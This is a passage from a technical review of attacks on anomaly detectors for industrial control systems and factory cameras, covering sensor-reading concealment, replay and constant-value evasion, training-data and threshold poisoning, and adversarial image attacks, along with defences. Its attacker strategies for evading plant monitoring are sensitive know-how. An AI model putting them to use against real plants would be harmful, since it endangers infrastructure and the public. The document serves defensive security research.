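Erba and colleagues also installed the detector on the live WADI testbed. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, using 62 sensors read every 10 seconds, and then ran it for seven hours while no attack was taking place. It raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, or about seven a day.

They then manipulated the testbed's pumps and valves in five ways copied from the WADI dataset. The detector caught four of the five manipulations without concealment, but none with either white-box or black-box concealment.

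The researchers physically manipulated the plant but simulated the falsified readings in software, using live data. They did not intercept traffic between the PLCs and the supervisory system, and they let the attacker change every sensor. The demonstration is good evidence that an attacker can compute false readings fast enough, since the black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds per step. It provides no evidence about how hard it is to get into the network, or how well concealment would work on a live plant if the attacker could change only four sensors.

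### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

Recall can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones when the attacker knows each detector well enough to always stay below its threshold, because every detector then has a recall of zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring the damage instead. They assume that the attacker knows the physical model, the test and the threshold, and adapts whenever the operator changes them. They plot how far this attacker can push a dangerous quantity, such as the acidity of the water, per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is the one under which an undetected attacker can push the quantity less.

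They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because some tests can wait for more readings before giving a result, so it is unclear what the rate would be a fraction of. It is also easier to plan control-room staffing around "one false alarm every three hours" than around a rate of 0.001.

The measure makes it possible to compare two ways of using a residual. A per-step test raises an alarm if the residual is above the threshold τ at any one step. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total:

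Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. Here rₖ is the residual at step k. The drift allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual size of the residual, so in normal operation the total keeps falling back towards zero. Small deviations that persist make it climb.

Suppose an attack lasts 100 steps and the sensor has no noise. Under a per-step test with a threshold of 0.5, the attacker can add an error of 0.5 at every step without raising an alarm, for a total error of 50. Under a cumulative-sum test with a drift allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 2, the attacker can add 2.05 at the first step, which brings the running sum to 2, but only 0.05 at each later step. The total error is then 2.05 + 99 × 0.05 = 7.

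In a water tank these errors accumulate, because the prediction for each step starts from the last reported level. The cumulative-sum test slows the drift but never stops it. Over 1,000 steps the total would be 52 with that test and 500 with the other. These thresholds were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A fair comparison would first adjust them until both tests raised false alarms equally often, as Urbina and colleagues did in their experiments.

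The researchers tested attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump doses the water with hydrochloric acid whenever the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH under 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. When the researchers faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump keep running despite "off" commands and falsely report that it had stopped, only the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. That test also caught all the random attacks they tried, so it would have received a perfect score in a conventional evaluation.

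They then tried attacks that stayed just below the threshold. When the cumulative-sum test used a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes. With the best non-linear model, this took more than five minutes. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely. The two extra minutes help only if someone would notice the problem by other means in that time.

The results for a storage tank were more encouraging. The PLC closes the inlet when the level sensor reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide 0.3 metres of water. Across 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the per-step test allowed an overflow unless its threshold was low enough to raise many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented overflows while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

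That is eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank. Urbina and colleagues consider this tolerable, but the operators of a plant with dozens of tanks might not. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it must rest on about three false alarms. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true average time between false alarms could be from 55 minutes to 13 hours.

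A limit on the damage an undetected attack can do seems a better basis for a requirement than recall under a particular attack. A plant's owner could demand that no undetected attack on the level sensor can hide 0.3 metres of water between two manual inspections, with no more than a stated number of false alarms a day. An engineer could test this, and it would limit something the owner cares about. The requirement would need an uncertainty estimate for the false alarms, because a detector can easily meet a limit on damage if nobody checks how often it raises an alarm.

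### Readings that ignore the physics

The damage measure depends on the quality of the model that produces the residuals. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested detectors against false readings that an attacker can prepare in advance. They tried replaying earlier readings, adding random noise to each sensor's average value, and, most crudely, repeating the average itself. A person looking at the screen would notice that the readings had stopped changing, but most of the detectors did not raise an alarm.

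| Detector | Data | Recall before | Recall with constant readings | Recall with all readings replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the normal pattern of one sensor | SWaT, a water treatment testbed | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules learned from all sensors | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |
| Cumulative-sum test on one sensor | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine on three sensors | Simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

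Many of the learned rules take the form "if this event happens, that should follow". When a plant appears to have stopped, no events happen, so the detector has nothing to check. Freezing or replaying only 4 of the 43 sensors reduced the detector's recall to 0.014.

The cumulative-sum test in the table is a version of the one Urbina and colleagues described. It failed because its autoregressive model predicted each reading only from earlier readings of the same sensor. If the sensor keeps reporting its average, the prediction is also close to the average, the residual is close to zero, and the running total never grows, so the attacker can hide any amount of damage for any length of time.

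The storage tank's model used the commands to its valve and pump as well. It predicted that

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (inflow − outflow)/area

where h is the water level. If the inlet is open, the outlet pump is off and the reported level stays the same, there is a residual of inflow/area at every step, and the running total soon crosses the threshold. To get round this, the attacker would have to falsify the record of the commands too. Urbina and colleagues had themselves found that models with inputs outperformed autoregressive ones, so the two studies agree better than the zero in the table suggests.

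The support vector machine, which learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data, resisted every attack except replay. It compares three sensors with one another and with their own values 100 steps earlier. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the earlier values, reporting each sensor's median reduced recall from 0.99 to zero. When they kept only one sensor and its earlier value, all their attacks succeeded. The machine was just as robust when they retrained it on normal data only, so its resistance did not depend on attack examples in the training data. When they replayed readings from two of its three sensors, recall fell only to 0.77.

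These comparisons have some weaknesses. The researchers rebuilt two of the detectors from published descriptions, and could not reproduce the original results for the learned rules on two of the three datasets. The cumulative-sum test caught only 28% of anomalous time steps to begin with. The one robust detector monitored three sensors in a simulator, and may not do as well with 82 in a real plant. But errors in rebuilding the detectors are unlikely to explain a recall of zero against a constant reading. A simple check for readings that have stopped changing would catch that attack, though not replay or well-chosen noise.

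### A certificate for time series

All these results concern particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do better. A certificate avoids this problem by covering every change up to a given size. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026; not the Liu and colleagues cited for the grid attacks) present what they describe as the first certificate for time-series anomaly detection that allows for shifts in time.

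The method starts from randomised smoothing. The detector adds random noise to the readings, scores the result, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final score is a chosen percentile p of the 1,000 scores, usually the median. This technique, called percentile smoothing, works with any existing detector without retraining.

Smoothing helps because a small change to the readings hardly alters the cloud of noisy copies around them. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the median score is above the alarm threshold. Suppose also that a lower percentile, p̲, is still above it. Then no change of length r or less can bring the median below the threshold, where

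r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p̲))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared differences. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.5 and p̲ = 0.1, meaning that about 90% of the noisy copies would raise an alarm, r = 0.5 × (0 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The length of a change is a poor measure of how much a time series has changed. If a pump's status switches from 0 to 1 one step late, the length of the change is 1, although the series is nearly the same. Dynamic time warping is a distance that stretches or compresses two series to align them as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. The distance between the original and the delayed switch is zero, so a certificate in this distance covers delays as well as small errors.

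To get one, Liu and colleagues need to show that any series within some warping distance e of the original is also within length r of it. They draw an envelope around the readings. At each step, its upper edge is the highest reading within a few steps on either side and its lower edge is the lowest. The half-width Δ at a step is the larger of the distances from the reading to the two edges. The total width is R = √(ΣΔ²), summed over all steps and channels. A new series that stays inside the envelope might have a warping distance of zero from the original, as far as this method can tell. If r is no larger than R, a change longer than r could fit entirely inside the envelope, so the certificate is zero. If r is larger than R, the published formula is

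e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

where M is the largest half-width.

For 100 steps of one sensor with r = 0.64, a half-width of 0.05 at every step gives R = 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.35. If the signal varies slightly more and the half-width is 0.07, then R = 0.7, which is more than r, so the certificate is zero.

The 0.35 also appears to be too high. The proof calculates the least by which a series longer than r can leave the envelope, on the assumption that such a series puts all of its excess into a single step. Spreading the excess across the steps makes it smaller. A series that moves by 0.0641 at each of the 100 steps has a length of 0.641, but it leaves the envelope by only 0.0141 per step, which gives an excess of length 0.141. The argument therefore supports a radius of r − R, about 0.14. The true safe radius may be larger, but the proof does not establish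 that. The rule that the certificate is zero when r is no larger than R is unaffected.

The published radii come from the same formula, so they are probably too large as well. Several of the largest also exceed 2.2, even though 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 cannot support an r above about 1.2 at the stated confidence of 99.9%.

### What the certificate gains and costs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence against a time-warping attack. They report F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, for one detector on four datasets.

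| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence, under attack | Smoothing certified by length, under attack | Smoothing certified by time warping, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover telemetry | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Computer servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1, a single-channel benchmark | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

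The certificate does not guarantee these large gains, because the attacker could make changes of up to 1.0 in warping distance, while the average certified radius for this detector was below 0.2 on all four datasets. The table is evidence that smoothing helps against one particular attack, but a certificate is meant to provide stronger evidence than that. The F1 scores are also "point-adjusted", which means that an entire anomaly counts as detected if the detector flags any part of it.

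The defence's effect on F1 for clean data varies so much that an average would be misleading. It raised F1 in 13 of 24 combinations of dataset and detector and lowered it in 11. On the water data, one detector's F1 fell from 0.778 to 0.550, another's stayed at about 0.51 and a third's rose from 0.515 to 0.598. Differences of a few hundredths probably mean little, since the same undefended detector scores 0.675 on the server data in one of the paper's tables and 0.575 in another. More noise usually increases the radius but worsens detection. On the server data, raising σ from 1 to 2 increased the average radius from 0.12 to 0.46 and cut F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

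A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict was right. Nearly all the verdicts of one detector on credit-card data were provably stable (99.86% of its inputs had a non-zero radius), but the detector was useless, with an F1 of 0.003.

The envelope is a serious obstacle for water plants. By default, it uses values up to four steps to either side, so when a pump switches once from 0 to 1, eight steps get a half-width of 1. That makes R at least 2.8, far above any r obtainable from 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The certificate would therefore be zero whenever a pump or valve had just switched, when an operator would most want to know whether the readings are genuine. More channels also increase R, and Liu and colleagues found weaker certificates on some datasets with many channels.

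The certificate guarantees that an alarm will survive small changes to the readings, which is also a different threat from the one in the WADI experiments. There, an attacker who controls four sensors can replace their readings with any values from the normal range, and the changes have to be about as large as the anomaly they hide.

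## Detectors that retrain on collected data: poisoning by attackers and by accident

The attackers in the water-plant experiments falsified readings after training was over, but many detectors continue to train after deployment. When a plant replaces a pump or a company opens an office, the old model of normal data starts raising false alarms, so operators retrain on recent data. Faber, Kanan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Anomaly Detection* that operators can unknowingly retrain on contaminated "normal" logs. The contamination can come from deliberate poisoning or an unnoticed fault.

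### Why supposedly normal data are a weak point

A spam filter trains on examples of both spam and legitimate mail, so thousands of correctly labelled messages can outweigh a few mislabelled ones. A detector trained only on normal data has no labelled anomalies to offset those mislabelled as normal. If its training set includes recordings of an overflowing tank, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the overflow, and a nearest-neighbour detector will find a close match for the next one.

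Nobody can check every row of a large log, so a common approach is to leave out whatever raised an alarm and retrain on the rest. This removes the obvious attacks, but any attack the detector missed goes into the next training set as normal data, and the retrained detector is then more likely to miss it again. The same can happen without an attacker. If a valve sticks for one day and nobody notices, that day makes up 1% of a 100-day training set.

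### Poisoning a detector of backbone traffic

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that applies PCA to traffic on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry data between cities. Their attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is collecting training data, so that a later flood of traffic won't raise an alarm. The junk only has to add enough variation to change which directions PCA keeps.

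Suppose normal traffic has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and a PCA detector keeps only the first, so a flood in the second direction raises an alarm. The attacker then adds bursts of 40 units in the second direction, in a random 10% of time slots. The bursts add a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 40² = 144. The second direction now varies more than the first, so PCA keeps it instead, and the flood gets a score near zero. Bursts of 20 units would add a variance of only 36, and PCA would still keep the first direction.

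A detector that discards data after an alarm would throw out bursts of 40 units, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slow attack. The attacker adds a little more junk each week, and each retraining makes the detector tolerate slightly more. Poisoning substantially increased the attacker's chance of going undetected.

Their defence was a version of PCA based on robust statistics. It uses measures of spread that a minority of extreme values cannot move far, such as the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the example, this is 6.7 in the first direction. In the second, poisoning raises it from 0.67 to about 0.77, whether the bursts are 40 units or 4,000, so the detector keeps the first direction. Poisoning had little effect on the robust detector, but the protection is limited because the median fails once about half the data are malicious.

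### How fast an attacker can move a centre

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much poisoned data an attack needs against a simpler detector. This detector averages n normal points to get a centre and raises an alarm for any point more than a fixed radius away. It uses each new point that raises no alarm to update the centre.

The attacker wants to move the centre towards an attack until the attack falls within the radius. The best strategy is to place each new point exactly one radius from the current centre, in the direction of the attack. A closer point would move the centre less, and the detector would reject a point further away.

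If the detector keeps all its data, the first malicious point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i points the total shift, in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

so a shift of D takes about n(eᴰ − 1) points. With n = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes about 6,400.

But genuine changes also move the centre more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of retraining, so detectors usually discard old data. Kloft and Laskov analysed a rule in which each new point replaces an average one, keeping n fixed. Each malicious point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so i points shift it by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes only 2,000 points.

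A true sliding window, which drops the oldest point, is worse for the defender, although they treat it as essentially the same case. After a shift of D, the new point lies at D + 1, while the point leaving the window comes from the original data and lies at 0 on average. The centre therefore moves by (D + 1)/n instead of 1/n. Until the original data run out, the shift after i replacements is about e^(i/n) − 1.

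| Shift, in radii | All data kept | New point replaces an average one | New point replaces the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

The table gives the number of malicious points needed when n = 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data. If normal data keep arriving too, they pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points. Under the rule that replaces an average point, each malicious point pushes the centre by 1/n and each normal one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the shift can never be expected to exceed

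D = ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and a shift of two radii would take two-thirds of the traffic.

Real attacks may need a much smaller shift. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web attack against recorded requests to a research institute, the attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. The formula implies that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of the most distant attack, which should have needed 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Generating that much traffic would be hard on a busy website but fairly easy on a quiet one. In a water plant, the limit does not protect a single sensor, because an attacker who controls the sensor supplies all of its readings.

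The limit also holds only if the detector keeps accepting normal data. Once the centre has moved far enough, some normal points fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose stopping updates when the false-alarm rate gets too high. Their detector started at a rate of 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a reasonable cut-off. In 1,000 normal requests, those rates give one and five expected false alarms, a difference that chance could easily hide. In 10,000 they give 10 and 50, which are easier to tell apart. The defence depends on how certain the estimated rate is, so they suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable.

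### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated plant data

Accidental contamination differs from an attack because nobody has chosen the bad rows to do the most harm. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this with data from SWaT, the water treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal data that they had contaminated by inserting random rows recorded during attacks, inserting the attack rows closest to the average normal row, or adding noise to some of the normal rows. The number of affected rows was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set, and they ran each combination three times.

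| Detector | F1, clean training data | Share of attack rows missed, clean training data | Worst F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on 30-step sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (density compared with neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angles between neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder on single rows | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
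| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram of each feature | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Distance from a robust centre | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

The three detectors that rely on close neighbours were among the best on clean data and the worst after contamination. About 12% of the rows come from attacks, so a detector that flagged every row would get an F1 of 0.22. At their worst, these three scored no higher, and each missed more than 70% of attack rows in at least one condition. Inserting random attack rows at a rate of only 1% cut the fifth-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.85 to 0.34.

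This is probably because a few bad rows are enough to mislead such a detector. If the training set contains five similar attack rows, the next such row is close to its fifth-nearest neighbour and looks normal. PCA and histograms summarise the whole training set, so 1% of bad rows hardly changes them. However, on clean data PCA missed 31% of attack rows and the isolation forest missed 42%, so an operator who is confident in the training data might reasonably prefer the local outlier factor.

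Random attack rows did the most damage overall. Rows close to the normal average were often less harmful at lower contamination levels, but at 10% they severely damaged the neighbour-based detectors. Noise made little difference, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each feature's own, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a badly faulty sensor.

Contamination probably hides a new attack less well than the study's results suggest. SWaT records one row per second, and for ten of the detectors the researchers split the rows at random, so one second of an attack could be in the contaminated training set and the next second in the test set. The results show that training on a recorded attack can hide a repeat of it, which is the situation careless retraining creates, but a different attack might still be detected. Some of the rows inserted into the sequence autoencoder's training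 data seem to come from the same period used to test it.

In other respects the study's design favours the detectors. It uses a single dataset, and the researchers chose a new threshold for each contaminated model using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which few operators have. They also did not optimise the contamination against any detector. PCA's good result is therefore compatible with its failure in *Antidote*, since PCA can cope with a lot of accidental contamination and still fail against an attacker who knows where to put it. In the backbone example, bursts of 20 units did not change the direction that PCA kept, but bursts of 40 replaced it, although both affected 10% of the data.

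### An optimised attack on a detector that learns online

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) optimised the poisoning samples in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Their attacker controls one sensor in SWaT and knows everything about the autoencoder detector, including when it retrains. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

In their simpler method, the attacker starts with a normal recording and an attack to hide, and tries a recording halfway between them. If it would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. If not, the detector retrains on it, and the next step starts from there. This continues until the attack itself raises no alarm.

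The researchers simulated seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level. When the autoencoder processed two time steps at once, all seven succeeded after between 1 and 11 poisoned recordings. With sequences of 10 to 30 steps, one attack always failed and some of the others needed more than 30 recordings. Across all sequence lengths, the method succeeded in 25 of 28 cases. A more complicated method that follows gradients worked better on artificial signals but succeeded in only 20 of 28 cases on SWaT.

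These success rates depend heavily on a loose threshold. The researchers scaled each sensor's readings to a range of width 1, and for four of the attacks they set the threshold at 0.2, which allows an error of a fifth of the range. They used 0.1 for the other three, two of which had been too easy to hide at 0.2. The attacker needed more recordings and failed more often at 0.1. The researchers found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 on this dataset without causing false alarms.

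Ten months earlier, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had reported that the same kind of detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the same dataset. Because such similar experiments gave opposite results, neither is a safe basis for a general claim about autoencoders. A later extension, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), added a simulated chemical plant and emphasized how hard it is to poison a system under dynamic control. The difficulty presumably arises because the controller reacts to each false reading and changes the readings of other sensors.

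The two groups also studied different dangers. Kravchik and colleagues' attacker needs few recordings but must know the detector and keep control of a sensor through repeated retraining. The contamination in Ozbek and colleagues' work requires no skill, but it takes thousands of rows, which one badly labelled archive could supply.

### When the threshold data are contaminated too

Contamination can also misplace a detector's threshold, even if its model separates attacks from normal data perfectly. Suppose an operator collects 10,000 supposedly normal rows and sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of scores, or 100 rows. If 200 of the rows come from an attack and the model scores all of them above every normal row, the top 100 scores all belong to attack rows. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attack scores, and the detector will miss about half of all similar attack rows.

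Let α be the share of scores the operator cuts off and c the share of attack rows in the data used to set the threshold. While c is below α, the threshold stays among the normal scores and the detector catches every attack. When c is larger, recall drops to about α/c. With α = 1%, contamination of 0.5% does not reduce recall, but contamination of 10% cuts it to about 10%. If the operator uses the highest score in the data as the threshold, a single attack row can be enough to reduce recall. Contaminated reference data cause the same problem for conformal p-values.

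A robust model does not help here, because the problem is the threshold. The detectors that stayed stable in the SWaT study might have done much worse if the researchers had set their thresholds this way on contaminated data. Watching for a rise in false alarms doesn't help either, because in the example the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to zero, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

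Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem by keeping the radius fixed, and noted that if a detector learned its radius, attackers could poison that too. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes such an attack on a system in which many computers contribute to a shared model of which programs normally start which others. A malicious participant reports rare events unrelated to the planned attack. These fill the tail of the score distribution and shift the alarm thresholds, so the planned attack no longer stands out.

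### Controls on data and retraining

Most of these problems have remedies that do not require a new model. The easiest is probably to keep the data used to set the threshold separate from the data the detector collects automatically. Someone should review this data, lock it and record any change. It will eventually go out of date, but a person should decide when to replace it, so that retraining does not change it automatically.

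Operators can quarantine new training data before the detector learns from them. If the quarantine lasts a month and an investigator discovers an intrusion after two weeks, the operator can delete the affected rows before they influence the detector. It makes sense to delete rows from shortly before and after the intrusion too, since Ozbek and colleagues list misaligned event windows among the ways attack data end up in normal archives, along with missing labels and careless merging of files.

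Before deploying a retrained model, the operator can run it on recordings of known attacks and compare its recall with the old model's. This should catch broad damage like the neighbour-based detectors suffered. It may miss deliberate poisoning, because a careful attacker hides one particular attack and leaves detection of everything else intact.

Slow poisoning is easier to notice if the operator compares each new model with the last one that a person reviewed, rather than with last week's. A centre that moves by 2% of a radius each week changes little from week to week, but after a year it has moved a whole radius. The operator can set a limit on the total shift, beyond which somebody has to find out why the data have changed. Keeping old models also lets the operator revert to one. Kloft and Laskov's analysis assumes that the detector returns to a safe state when false alarms pass a set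 limit.

An operator who collects data from many sources can limit how much each one contributes. If one sensor supplies all the data about a tank, the better options are a tighter threshold and longer sequences, both of which made poisoning harder in Kravchik and colleagues' experiments. A supplier could also state how much poisoned data a detector can tolerate. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker should expect to need against several common methods, including the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine.

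Quarantining new data, locking the threshold set and testing the detector on known attacks are worth requiring even where nobody can name a plausible attacker, because a stuck valve can also contaminate a training set. These measures make the detector adapt more slowly. After a plant replaces a pump, a month's quarantine means a month of extra false alarms unless someone approves the new data sooner. Faber and colleagues describe human feedback as scarce, and the people who would have to approve the data are often the ones who investigate the alarms.

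## Factory cameras: robust training where an attacker is hard to name

Factories use anomaly detectors to find scratched, dented or badly assembled products in photographs. Researchers have trained these detectors to withstand deliberate attacks, with large gains on the standard benchmark. But it is hard to say who would attack a factory's detector, and the robust detectors are noticeably worse at finding ordinary defects.

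### Visual inspection and its standard benchmark

A camera photographs each product on the line, and the detector scores the photograph. Manufacturers usually train the detector only on photographs of good products. PatchCore, a common nearest-neighbour method, runs these photographs through an existing neural network and stores the network's description of each small patch. It scores a new photograph by how far its patch descriptions are from the nearest stored ones.

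Most researchers test on MVTec AD, a benchmark from the software company MVTec. It covers ten kinds of object, such as screws and toothbrushes, and five textures, such as carpet and wood. It has 3,629 normal photographs for training and 1,725 for testing (*MambaADv2*, 2026), and includes 73 types of defect (*Unveiling the Unseen*, 2023). The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random defective product gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one. Guessing gives 50%, and PatchCore gets about 99%.

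That figure rests on a small sample. According to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), the toothbrush category has 42 test photographs, of which only 12 show good toothbrushes. If the detector flagged none of the 12, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

Real production lines are also harder than the benchmark. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCore on VAD, a dataset with more than 20 types of real-world defect, and its AUROC was 88.0%. They also set the threshold so that the detector missed only 2% of defective parts, because a missed defect usually costs a manufacturer far more than a false alarm. At that threshold, PatchCore passed 16.5% of the good parts and raised false alarms on the rest.

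### A change too small to see

The standard attack on an image detector is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker has a copy of the detector and works out, for every colour value in the photograph, whether raising or lowering it would move the anomaly score in the desired direction. Each value then moves a small step that way:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + y · α · sign(∇A(xₜ))

Here A is the anomaly score, α is the step size, and y is −1 for a defective product (to lower its score) and +1 for a good one (to raise it). After each step, the attacker pulls back any value that has moved more than a limit ε from the original. A typical limit is 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, a change nobody would notice.

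Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. Suppose a detector scaled each value to between 0 and 1, multiplied it by either +0.001 or −0.001, and added up the results to get a score. Moving every value by 2/255 in the worst direction would change the score by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.0035. Real detectors are more complicated, but they have the same weakness.

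In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) tested five undefended detectors on MVTec AD. The detectors' AUROC was between 85% and 99% on clean photographs, but fell to between 0% and 2.3% under attacks limited to 2/255. At that level, a detector nearly always gives a normal image a higher anomaly score than a defective one.

An AUROC near zero is much worse than guessing, and it is possible only because the test alters photographs of both good and defective products. Suppose a good product scores 4, a defective one scores 10, and an attacker can shift any score by 4. Someone hiding defects would lower the 10 to 6, which is still higher than 4. The benchmark attack also raises the 4 to 8, so the order reverses. The hidden defect would pass if the detection threshold were 7 but not if it were 5. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate,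 with only the defective photographs altered, would measure this threat better.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. The engineer takes a batch of training photographs and runs a short attack on each one, to find the permitted change that most increases the network's error. The engineer then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered photographs, and repeats this with the next batch. Formally, the aim is to find weights θ that achieve

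min over θ of the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ)

where L is the error, y is the label, and the maximum is over every change δ that moves no colour value by more than ε.

Adversarial training works for a classifier that has examples of every class, but an inspection detector has only good products to train on. The attack can raise the scores of these products during training, so the network learns to keep them low, but it doesn't learn to keep a defective product's score high when an attacker tries to lower it. In the extreme case, a network that gives every photograph the same score is perfectly robust but can't detect any defects.

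Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) found in *PatchGuard* that adversarial training does little for existing detectors. Adversarial training raised PatchCore's AUROC under attack from 3.9% to 14.3%, still far worse than guessing, and lowered its AUROC on clean images from 99.1% to 92.3%.

The usual solution is to make synthetic anomalies by damaging photographs of good products. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, do this with a method called COBRA. They apply at least two random distortions, such as erasing a region, pasting one part of the image onto another, or rotating it. Some distorted photographs still look normal, such as one of a rotated hazelnut, so they estimate how likely each result would be among normal images. If a result isn't in the least likely 5%, they distort it again.

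COBRA then trains a network to turn each photograph into a point, so that normal images lie close together and anomalies far away. The standard technique, contrastive learning, pulls together two lightly altered copies of the same photograph and pushes all other pairs apart. Some of those pairs show two good products, which should stay close together. Mirzaei and colleagues call these spurious negative pairs. COBRA keeps them in its formula but adds a term that pushes each photograph away from its own damaged version. The added term raised AUROC under attack on MVTec AD from 58.7% to 68.2%, and adding an ordinary classifier that separates normal from damaged photographs raised it to 75.1%.

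The synthetic anomalies matter more than the new term. Without synthetic anomalies, COBRA got 10.8% under attack, and with rotation alone it got 12.9%. An older method that cuts out a piece of the image and pastes it elsewhere got 70.8%, which is most of the benefit of the full method. Pasting probably works better than rotation because a pasted patch resembles a local defect, unlike a rotated carpet.

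PatchGuard places the damage more carefully, by estimating which part of the photograph shows the product and distorting a small rectangle there. Because the location is known, the network can learn to score each patch separately. The network is a vision transformer, which combines information from different patches, and an extra training term makes it spread its attention over more of them. That term raised AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1% and lowered clean AUROC by about one point.

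The rest of PatchGuard seems to matter more than the synthetic anomalies that Nafez and colleagues emphasise. GLASS, an existing detector that also makes synthetic anomalies, reached only 26.7% under attack after adversarial training. PatchGuard reached 62.0% when they gave it GLASS's anomalies.

Cao and colleagues had taken a different approach in 2024 that needed no synthetic anomalies. Their detector, AdvRAD, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The detector adds enough random noise to a photograph to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. Because the model was trained only on good products, it tends to repair defects as well, so the difference between the original and the result can serve as the anomaly score. Diffusion models worked badly when they were used only to clean photographs for another detector, because the cleaning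 also removed the defects.

| Defence | Limit on each colour value | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD attack | Undefended detectors under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD (2024) | 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% | 0% to 2.3% |
| COBRA (2025) | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% | 1.3% to 7.2% |
| PatchGuard (2025) | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% | 0% to 13.7% |

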